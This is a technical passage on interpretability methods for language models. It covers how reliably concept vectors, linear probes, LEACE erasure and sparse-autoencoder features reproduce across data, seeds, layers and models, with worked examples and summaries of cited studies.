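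The participation ratio depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole activation space preserves every angle between vectors, but it can change a vector's ratio from 1 to d. A low ratio therefore doesn't indicate that a concept is simple or that its direction is reliable.

Researchers also use the same formula for different purposes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of whether language models' open-ended answers are too much alike, applies it to a covariance matrix. The ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the matrix's i-th principal direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and d if the variation is equal in all d directions.

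| What the formula describes | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates of one concept vector | Median in the hundreds | Scherbakov and colleagues |
| A whole set of 1,036 concept vectors in Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | Scherbakov and colleagues |
| The differences between paired examples of one concept | 20–78 in gemma-2-2b, 3–14 in other model families | *Geometric Evolution Maps* |

Four directions account for half of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, but it takes 46 to reach 90 per cent, so the value of 10.3 does not mean that ten directions are enough to describe them.

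### Correlated coordinates

A probe's weights depend on how the coordinates vary together, so deleting one coordinate can change the weights on all the others. The easiest probe to analyse is the linear discriminant, which has the weights

w = S⁻¹δ,

where δ is the mean difference and S is the covariance matrix within each pole. If the activations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance in both poles, no other linear probe separates them better. When the scatter is the same in all directions, w points along the difference in means, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes.

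Take two coordinates with a mean difference of (1, 0). Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8:

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The optimal weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same mean in both poles, but it gets a large weight because it helps cancel noise. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both annoyance and message length, while the second rises only with length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes much of the effect of length and keeps all of the effect of annoyance. The optimal weights give an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the first coordinate alone.

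If we delete the second coordinate, the only direction left is (1, 0). Its cosine with the original weights is 0.78, so the probe vector has turned by 39 degrees, even though the two means are equal in the deleted coordinate. The difference-in-means vector is (1, 0) before and after the deletion.

With a third coordinate, we can also see the remaining weights change. Suppose it too has variance 1, no mean difference, and a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. The optimal weights are then (1, −0.44, −0.44). Deleting the third coordinate and refitting gives (1, −0.8), because only the second coordinate is left to cancel the noise. The vector turns by 26 degrees, compared with 22 if the third weight is dropped without refitting.

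Deleting coordinates is a real test for probes, but a large turn in the probe's direction can mean either that the deleted coordinates carried part of the concept or that they cancelled noise in the others. The mean difference on the deleted coordinates helps distinguish these cases. In the example it is zero, so the deleted coordinate could only have cancelled noise.

How far the vector turns also depends on the probe's settings. As the penalty on the length of the weights grows, the direction of a logistic regression vector approaches that of the difference in means, if both poles have the same number of examples. A heavily penalised probe may therefore turn less than a lightly penalised one when the researcher deletes the same coordinates.

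### Outliers and high-variance directions

One extreme coordinate can make unrelated vectors look alike. If two vectors each have 1,000 independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their cosine is close to 0. Setting the first entry of both to 50 makes the dot product about 2,500 and each squared length about 3,500, so the cosine rises to about 0.71. Deleting that entry from both brings the cosine back to about 0.

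Some language models have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them "rogue dimensions" and studied them in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates per layer. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and split each cosine into the contributions of its coordinates,

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|).

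In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. In the final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large constant value in one coordinate would raise every cosine without changing which tokens look most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the top coordinate also affected which tokens look similar by deleting it and comparing the new cosines with the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, the two sets shared only 3 per cent of their variance, so the deletion almost entirely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. The coordinates that dominated the cosine correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, but they did not similarly dominate the models' predictions.

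Taking the difference in means cancels an extreme value shared by both poles, but it doesn't cancel extreme variation. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. If we shuffle the labels and compute vectors from two separate samples, sampling error in that one coordinate dominates both vectors. Their cosine then has a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.03 without that coordinate. Strong agreement or disagreement between two halves of the data may therefore be due to chance.

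Newer models can also have extreme values, usually called massive activations. Scherbakov and colleagues' participation ratios are indirect evidence that these need not dominate a concept vector. The median ratio is in the hundreds, so for at least half of their concepts, no coordinate holds more than a tenth of the vector's squared length. This may not hold for vectors from a single token, because they averaged over many tokens, left out the first fifty tokens of each story, and subtracted matched stories. One can easily list the largest contributions to a cosine and recompute it without them.

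Large variance can also lie along a direction that combines many coordinates. Researchers find such directions with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, and project out the first few. If a share s of a difference-in-means vector's squared length lies in the removed directions, the cosine between the old and new vectors again follows from algebra and equals √(1 − s).

A concept vector's rotation should be compared with that of shuffled-label vectors, which tend to lie along high-variance directions. If ten directions account for half the variance, a shuffled-label vector has on average half its squared length in them, and removing them turns it by about 45 degrees. A concept vector with only a fifth of its squared length in those directions would turn by 27 degrees, so it depends on them less than a shuffled-label vector does.

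The effect on split-half agreement is more useful, because removing directions may take away a larger share of the noise than of the signal. Suppose the noise ratio k is 10, and the ten directions carry half the noise but only a fifth of the squared mean difference. Removing them lowers k to 10 × 0.5/0.8, or 6.25. With 50 examples per pole, the expected agreement between independent estimates rises from 0.83 to 0.89. If the directions carried four fifths of the squared mean difference, k would rise to 25 and the agreement would fall to 0.67. Deleting coordinates at random reduces noise and signal in equal proportion, so the expected agreement stays about the same.

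### Projecting out the concept vector

After projecting out a concept vector, a researcher can train a new classifier on what remains. If the classifier still separates the poles, some information about the concept lies outside the removed direction. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of vector removed.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a class is its output at the class's mean, and with a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. When the means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, so giving that output for every message does at least as well as the classifier.

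Projecting out the difference in means makes the two means equal on the data used to compute them. One projection is enough, however many coordinates the vector has.

The theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers, which could still distinguish the poles if, for example, pleased messages lay at −2 and 2 along some direction and annoyed ones at 0. It also applies to the loss, not accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of pleased messages lie at 1 and the other 10 per cent at −9, while all the annoyed ones lie at 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression would give this direction zero weight, yet a threshold of 0.5 would classify 95 per cent of a balanced sample correctly.

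Projecting out a probe vector does not give the same guarantee. In the correlated example, the probe points along (1, −0.8) and the mean difference is (1, 0). Removing the probe vector shortens the mean difference to 0.62 of its original length. A new classifier on the remaining direction has an AUROC of 0.63, down from 0.88 but still above chance. Removing the mean difference would lower the AUROC to 0.5.

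The same contrast appears in real activations. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* projected different vectors out of the activations and trained a new classifier each time to pick the more pleasant of two events. Projecting out the weight vector from logistic regression, the most accurate method, had no detectable effect. Projecting out the difference in means worked about as well as LEACE, the method described below. A probe can therefore be accurate even if its vector doesn't contain most of the information.

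That experiment also shows why the new classifier needs separate data. When the researchers trained it on the examples they had used to find the difference in means, its accuracy was about 50 per cent, as the theorem requires. It was above 50 per cent when they trained it on the other half of the training set.

Sampling error explains the gap. An estimate from n examples per pole has a cosine of about √(n/(n + k)) with the limiting direction, so projecting it out leaves a fraction

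√(k/(n + k))

of the true mean difference. With a noise ratio of 10 and 100 examples per pole, 30 per cent of its length remains. A classifier can use this remainder, especially if it lies along a direction with little noise. Projection is therefore a much stricter test of an estimated direction than classification.

### Repeated projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection is an older method that removes probe vectors one after another. The researcher trains a linear classifier and projects the activations onto the nullspace of its weight vector, which is the set of all directions at right angles to that vector. The researcher then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process until the classifier does no better than chance. In the correlated example this takes two rounds, which remove the whole two-dimensional space.

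LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the class means in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It whitens the activations, projects out the directions that correlate with the labels, and reverses the whitening. For two poles, the formula in *LEACE* reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀS⁻¹(x − m)) / (δᵀS⁻¹δ),

where m is the overall mean and S is now the covariance of all the activations together. The fraction uses the discriminant's weights to estimate how far x lies towards one pole. LEACE then subtracts that amount along the mean difference δ. It reads the concept with a probe vector and removes it along the difference-in-means vector, so each has the role that suits it.

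In the correlated example, with the overall mean at zero, ordinary projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), while LEACE turns it into (0.8x₂, x₂). LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts, because that part carries no information about the pole. With poles of equal size, LEACE makes a mean squared change of 0.61, compared with 1.25 for ordinary projection. *LEACE* proves that no other linear removal that equalises the means makes a smaller change on average, whichever inner product is used to measure the change.

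The difference in means and LEACE remove linear information from the fitted data equally well, but LEACE does less damage to the rest of the activations. This matters when the researcher wants to use the activations afterwards.

### Counting a concept's directions

The number of rounds that iterative projection needs depends on how the concept vectors are computed, so it is not a reliable count of the directions in which a model represents a concept. In the example, projection on the same data needs two rounds with probe vectors and one with the difference in means.

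With two poles there is only one mean difference, so one projection always removes the linear information from the fitted data, even if the network represents annoyance in fifty different ways. With K classes, the differences among the means span at most K − 1 directions, so the number of classes limits how many directions need to be removed, regardless of the network. For the seven days of the week the limit is six, but if the means formed a perfect circle, only two would need to be removed.

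For a more informative count, a researcher could collect the difference-in-means vectors for many writers, languages and topics, correct for sampling noise, and count the directions they span. This number would describe the concept across those groups, whereas the number of rounds of iterative projection also depends on the covariance and the classifier's settings. In Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, for example, the systematic rotation between the two writers was about 29 degrees. Projecting out the limiting vector for one writer would leave 48 per cent of the length of the other writer's mean difference, because the sine of 29 degrees is 0.48.

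This argument gives reason to doubt a conclusion in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (Zhao, 2026). The study gave sentences scores from −5 for states such as despair to 5 for states such as unity, and trained a linear regression to predict the scores from four models' sentence embeddings. Projecting out the regression's weight vector lowered R², the share of variance in the scores that the regression explains, by 0.11 to 0.15, leaving between 0.52 and 0.64. Zhao takes this as a sign that the attribute can't be reduced to a single axis.

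That may be true, but a large remainder is also expected after removing regression weights from correlated coordinates. For continuous scores, the counterpart of the difference in means is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the score. Projecting out that one vector would reduce R² to zero for a linear regression fitted to the same data.

### Random directions and harder controls

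The effect of projecting out a concept vector needs a comparison, because removing any direction discards some information. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports the largest comparison of this kind, covering 17 concepts and 29 base models, with 250 pairs of matched sentences per concept. The study projected each concept's difference-in-means vector out of the model's activations as it ran, at a layer just past a peak in the concept's separation. Separation is the distance between the means of the concept's two poles, divided by the typical spread within a pole.

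Projecting out the concept vector reduced the separation by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. In all 472 combinations of concept and model, the concept vector had a larger effect than any of ten random directions. The average leaves out 21 combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which projecting out the concept vector did not reduce the separation.

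The concept vectors' effect is large, but random directions are a weak baseline because their average squared overlap with any fixed direction is only 1/d, where d is the model's width. The models have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so 1/d lies between 0.02 and 0.195 per cent, a range that includes the observed 0.07 per cent. The control's result was therefore predictable from the models' width. The median ratio between the two effects, about 2,550, also mostly reflects width, since doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. The study uses the ratio only as a description.

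A confound would also pass this control. In the kettle shop, the difference in means was c + 0.6f, where c is the effect of mood and f is the effect of the web form. Projecting out f shortens the mean difference by 14 per cent, about 200 times the average effect of the random directions, although f has nothing to do with mood. The control rules out only the possibility that removing any direction would have the same effect.

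Shuffled labels give another control. When Zhao projected out directions learned from shuffled scores, R² changed by 0.00 in all four models.

This control is a stricter test for some estimators than for others. A difference-in-means vector from shuffled labels tends to point along high-variance directions, so removing it can remove a noticeable part of the activations. Ordinary regression divides by the variance, so with shuffled scores its weights are largest in directions where the activations hardly vary, and removing such a direction changes little. The zeros in Zhao's experiment are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

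Vectors for known confounds and for other concepts are more demanding controls than random directions or shuffled labels. If projecting out a length vector reduces the separation between pleased and annoyed messages nearly as much as projecting out the annoyance vector does, the separation may partly reflect message length, which the other two controls could not reveal.

A small effect from removing a concept vector needs as careful an interpretation as a large one, because the vector may be poorly estimated. In gemma-2-2b, projecting out the concept vector left a new probe's score on held-out examples unchanged at about 0.95. In GPT-2, the same procedure lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. An earlier interpretation attributed the Gemma results to the model's architecture, but *Geometric Evolution Maps* now attributes them to poor estimates of the direction. The paper split the sentence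 pairs in half and computed a vector for each concept from each half. The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.76 in gemma-2-2b, compared with 0.97 in seven other models.

The study uses the same formula as the noise ratio to fit how agreement grows with the number of pairs, and finds a median k of about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. With n = 250 pairs, projecting out the estimate would then leave a fraction √(k/(n + k)) of the true mean difference, which is about 40 per cent in gemma-2-2b and 11 per cent in GPT-2. This calculation is not in the paper, but it helps explain why a new probe could still do so well on the Gemma activations. Some of the concepts whose agreement grows most slowly, including deception, would need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 pairs to reach an agreement of 0.95, though these numbers are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

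*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper, treats the weak effects in the Gemma models as uninformative about whether the concept has a causal role, because the researcher may have removed the wrong direction. A split-half test before the projection would reveal this problem.

### Disabling units earlier in the network

Deleting a stored coordinate affects only that coordinate, but disabling a unit in the running network can change every activation in later layers, because those layers compute with the altered values. Estimating a difference-in-means vector from the new activations therefore tests whether the direction at a later layer depends on particular parts of the earlier computation, and the result cannot be worked out in advance by algebra.

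*Geometric Evolution Maps* reports a similar experiment that removed directions instead of units. In three models, it projected out concept directions at several depths, separately and together, for concepts whose separation peaks more than once. In 37 of 42 cases, removing a concept's direction only at the earlier depths reduced its separation at the deepest one, by an average of 15 to 40 per cent depending on the model. The earlier removal had changed the activations a researcher would use to estimate the later vector.

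The experiment measured separation but not how far a re-estimated vector would turn from the original, which could explain one of its results. In two of the three models, removing the directions at all depths together reduced the final separation less than removing only the most effective one. The earlier removals may turn the concept's direction at later layers, so that the stored vector no longer fits and removes too little, or the removals may actually counteract each other. Re-estimating the vector after each removal would help distinguish these explanations, and the angle between the old and new vectors would directly measure stability.

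The value at which the researcher fixes a unit also matters. For a coordinate with a mean of 180, like the one in XLNet, zero is an extreme value that the later layers never normally receive, so any turn in the concept vector may result from this unusual input. Fixing the unit at its mean over both poles removes its variation without introducing an extreme value. For comparison, the researcher can disable the same number of randomly chosen units at the same layer many times and measure the turn after each.

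## Comparing directions across training runs, layers and models

Removing data or dimensions tests a vector from one layer of one trained network. Researchers can also check whether the same direction appears in another training run, at another layer or in a different model.

Repeating the training changes little for the two methods that use labels. A difference in means is an average, so the same examples always give the same direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights has a single best solution, which every complete training run reaches. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lead to different solutions on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the SAE training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The random starting weights, which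 researchers set with a number called the seed, help determine which one the training reaches.

### Where a cosine makes sense

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model consist of directions in the same activation space. After matching their features, a researcher can therefore use the cosine to measure how closely the directions in each pair align.

The layers of a single model also share coordinates if the activations come from the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) relies on this argument when it compares steering vectors from different layers.

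Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. Their activation spaces may differ in size, and even if two models have the same architecture, there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate to serve the same purpose in both when they started from different random weights. If the kettle shop estimates an annoyance vector in each of two models, we should expect a cosine near zero between the vectors even if both models represent annoyance in the same way. The researcher has to align the two spaces first, or compare how concepts relate to each other within each model.

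### Matching features

An SAE stores two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector is used to measure how strongly the feature is present. To rebuild the activation, the SAE adds the decoder vector, scaled by that strength. Most comparisons use the decoder vectors.

Best-match comparison takes each feature in dictionary A and finds the feature in dictionary B with the highest cosine. One-to-one matching pairs every feature in A with a different feature in B, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the average cosine. Suppose A has two features for complaints, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to the only complaint feature in B, and both have a cosine of 0.1 to B's other feature. Best-match comparison finds a close counterpart for both complaint features, but one-to-one matching finds one only for the first and pairs the second with B's other feature, at a cosine of 0.1.

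The choice of method has made little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched features with both methods. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by 98 per cent.

The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7. Chance alone would almost never produce a match this close. Among 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.14. Real features are spread unevenly, so a better control is to rotate one whole dictionary at random, which keeps the angles among its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found no pair of features above 0.7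 with this control.

But the threshold is a lenient test of whether two features are the same. It allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between them, so two features at right angles to each other can both match a third.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, so they could score each feature separately. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95 per cent and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent. The average rate over all features is also the share of features that a typical second run will reproduce.

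### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of one feedforward block of the language model Pythia 160M. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart with a similarity of 0.7 or more. By this test, 42 per cent of the features were shared, compared with 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

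They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each run, only about 1 per cent would have gone unmatched in all eight, so features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. Many that appeared in only one run had a clear interpretation, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a clear interpretation does not show that another run would find the feature.

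Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences directly. Their SAEs had 16,384 features and kept only the 64 strongest for each token, a design called TopK. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The paper gives two sets of figures for this setting, with 52 or 45 per cent of features stable and 10 or 8 per cent unstable.

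To measure how much stable and unstable features matter, they deleted features from the rebuilt activations and put the result back into the running model. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent on average, compared with 0.44). Deleting the unstable features still had only a small effect on the reconstruction and on the model's next-token predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. This is partly to be expected, because the training objective puts strong pressure on every run to find directions that remove a lot of reconstruction error.

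Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it. Of the descriptions of unstable features, 39 per cent contained the word "substring" and 4 per cent contained "phrase". For stable features, the figures were 11 and 32 per cent. Typical unstable features respond to words beginning with "Tor" or "Whit", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

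### Sparsity, training time and crowding

Lim and colleagues varied k, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps per token. At each setting they trained SAEs from three seeds on the small model Pythia 70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, 64 per cent of features were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256.

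At k = 256, 69 per cent of the features were dead (never active). This explains only part of the collapse, because only about 16 per cent of the live features were stable. A more likely reason is that the activations have only 512 dimensions, so with 256 features available for each token, many different dictionaries can rebuild the activations almost equally well. The other two studies also found that a larger k lowers stability, though less abruptly. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 per cent.

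Training an SAE for longer makes a larger share of its features stable, up to a point. Among the live features that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable at k = 64, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. The best sign was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. It distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active. Six statistics together reached 0.87. A classifier fitted to Pythia 70M reached 0.82 on a larger Pythia model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse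 than guessing, but rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's own range raised this to 0.77.

Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected isolated features to recur because nothing nearby could take their place. A crowded region gives a feature many chances of a spurious match, which could have explained the result, so they compared the tokens on which matched features were active. The median correlation between the activity of a stable feature and that of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches were therefore genuine, and they were closest in the most crowded regions.

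### Why the percentages differ

The headline figures from these studies answer different questions.

| Study | Dictionary | A feature counts if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | encoder and decoder match the same feature in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | the same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | the decoder matches in one other run, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
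| Gerasimov and colleagues | the same | the decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 runs | 45–52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 features, k = 64 | the decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |

The 30 and 42 per cent describe pairs of runs, so they should be compared with the 75 per cent figure rather than the share of stable features. That comparison is still imperfect, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match and used larger dictionaries, which overlapped less in their tests. The label "stable" also depends on the number of runs. A feature with a true reappearance rate of 0.8 has a 64 per cent chance of reappearing in both of two other runs, even though its rate is well below the 95 per cent standard.

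Stability also depends on the type of SAE. An older design penalises the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number, as TopK does. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of such an SAE's features were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity. Brzozowski and Chung note that another group found TopK more consistent, and that differences in the number of dead features may partly explain the conflicting results.

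All three studies also trained every run on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so the dictionaries might match less closely if the data order also varied between runs.

### Different axes for the same subspace

An unstable feature may be an accident of one run, or it may be one of many ways to represent something learned in every run. For example, two runs may learn the same plane but represent it with different axes. If one run's axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other's are rotated by 45 degrees, each axis has a cosine of 0.71 with its counterpart. Both features then count as reappearing at a cosine threshold of 0.7, but neither does at 0.75.

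With more dimensions, the axes can differ further. In a four-dimensional subspace, a second set of perpendicular axes can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis of the first set. No feature would then reappear at a cosine of 0.7, even though the two subspaces are identical.

Sparsity normally helps determine which axes an SAE learns. If most activations lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), an SAE that learns those axes can reconstruct each activation with one active feature, while an SAE that learns rotated axes needs two. The choice of axes becomes arbitrary when the activations fill the plane more evenly.

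To test whether this could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Of these, 80 were spread through the whole space and 20 were confined to one plane. Each data point combined eight directions by adding them together. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspace they spanned was clearly more similar between runs than expected by chance.

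In GPT-2 they measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions the features spread over. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, once they are scaled to sum to 1. The unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable features occupied about 620. The principal directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own.

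That overlap is less striking than it sounds because these subspaces are large. In 768 dimensions, a random 450-dimensional subspace contains on average 59 per cent of any vector's squared length. The comparison is informative mainly for the first few dozen directions, where chance overlap is small.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors. It worked about as well on other runs, with an F1 score of around 0.7. F1 combines the share of unstable features found with the share of detections that are correct. If a tenth of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.18. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a recognisable region of the space.

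The region also appears useful for reconstructing activations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the brief training moved some of its features towards directions that reappear less often.

Lim and colleagues argue that their activity test counts against the shared-subspace explanation, because a feature's match in another run is active on the same tokens and is not just a nearby direction. But their test covers stable features, and the explanation is mainly about unstable ones. Both can be right, since a matched feature is usually the same feature in both runs, and features without a match may still span a subspace that reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise,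 but have not shown that it accounts for every unstable feature.

A researcher with a single unstable feature can collect the features most similar to it from several runs and use principal angles to compare the subspaces they span in each run. If the subspace recurs, it is a better object of study than any one of the features.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE to make dictionaries more stable. The method first groups the activations into clusters, then requires every feature to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version also allows a small offset. Separate runs produced much more similar dictionaries than separate runs of ordinary SAEs did.

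Brzozowski and Chung argue that this similarity came from the shared starting point. In the original experiments, every run used the same cluster centres as its initial features, so the distance between any two dictionaries was zero before training. They distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, meaning that runs with different starting points move towards each other during training. Runs that start from the same features can agree at the end even if training doesn't bring different starting points closer together.

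They tested the two ingredients separately, on image activations from the vision model DinoV2 and text activations from Pythia 160M. The distance in this table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, and R² is the share of variance the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Distance between runs, images | Distance between runs, text | R², images | R², text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
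| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, same shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung present a second ablation, an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, but it performs the same computation as the ordinary SAE with the shared start, so their identical scores count as only one piece of evidence.

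Another experiment tracked the distance between paired runs, measured by best matches, as they trained on text. Archetypal SAEs with random starting weights began about 0.88 apart and ended 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs ended 0.17 apart. The runs still converged under the archetypal constraint, but more slowly.

The choice of metric added to the confusion, because without centring, cosine similarity gives higher scores to any method that keeps features close to the shared mean. The original paper describes standardising the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

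The evidence covers one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one language model, and the original hyperparameters. It shows that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the constraint, but the constraint might still help in other settings. A shared starting point is a problem when agreement between the dictionaries is used as evidence about the network, though not when the aim is simply to get the same dictionary twice.

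The same problem can arise in comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 depended on the shared seed.

### Changing the training data of a dictionary

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, changed both the seed and the data. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on models that place images and captions in one space. Across five seeds on SigLIP2, the average cosine after one-to-one matching was 0.16. But 512 features accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation strength, and when they compared only the 512 strongest features of each run, the average rose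 to 0.92. If those features were paired the same way in both calculations, the other 3,584 would have an average cosine of about 0.05, which is practically no resemblance.

Rarely used features can still be meaningful. Some responded to yaks or to Valentine's Day hearts, but such pictures are too rare to affect the reconstruction much, so a training run may or may not learn a feature for them.

They then trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and text, from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of images or text produced more features of that kind, but the strongest features of both kinds seemed to remain. The evidence for this is weaker than for the seeds because it consists of two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts angles and distances. Matching the 512 strongest features between mixtures and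 reporting their cosines would test this directly.

### Rotation from layer to layer

*The Concept Allocation Zone* defines directional stability in the narrow sense, as the cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers:

DS(l) = d(l)·d(l − 1).

Here d(l) is the difference-in-means vector at layer l, scaled to length 1. A DS(l) value near 1 means the direction barely moved, and a sharp drop marks a layer where it shifted. A second measure, 1 − |DS(l)|, ignores the sign, so it counts a complete reversal as no change, while DS(l) counts it as a large one.

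Studies differ widely on how fast concept vectors rotate from layer to layer. Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine kinds of risk-taking vector across layers. For eight of them, the absolute cosine fell to about 0.5 over two layers and to near zero over eight. The exception was computed by averaging activations over the model's own responses, while most of the others came from the last token of a prompt. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), by contrast, a vector for analogies had a cosine above 0.95 between adjacent layers throughout the last ten layers of Gemma-2-9B and the last six of a Llama model.

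*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 among vectors for three kinds of prompt cue, taken from layers as far apart as 12 and 41 of Gemma-3 12B. In another comparison, a vector from layer 3 resembled none of the vectors it was compared with. How quickly the direction changes across layers evidently depends on the model, the depth and the method used to extract the vector.

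Small turns also add up across layers, because the cosines multiply if each layer turns the vector in a new direction. A cosine of 0.95 per layer becomes 0.63 after nine layers. A cosine of 0.5 over two layers corresponds to 0.71 per layer, which gives a cosine of 0.06 after eight layers.

A concept's old direction can persist in later layers even when the cosine between layers is low. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the unscaled concept vector at layer l, v(l), is the vector from the layer before plus whatever difference layer l contributes. If the old vector is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the new vector is (1, 1). The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.71, but the poles are as far apart along the old direction as before. Dividing v(l + n)·v(l) by the squared length of v(l) gives 1 if the old part is intact and 0 if later layers have cancelled it.

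Adjacent-layer cosines can also overstate reliability. A poorly estimated vector can have a DS close to 1 because the two vectors come from the same texts, and the residual stream carries much of the sampling error from one layer to the next along with the concept. The remedy is to estimate the vector at layer l from one half of the data and the vector at layer l − 1 from the other half, then correct their cosine for attenuation using each layer's split-half agreement.

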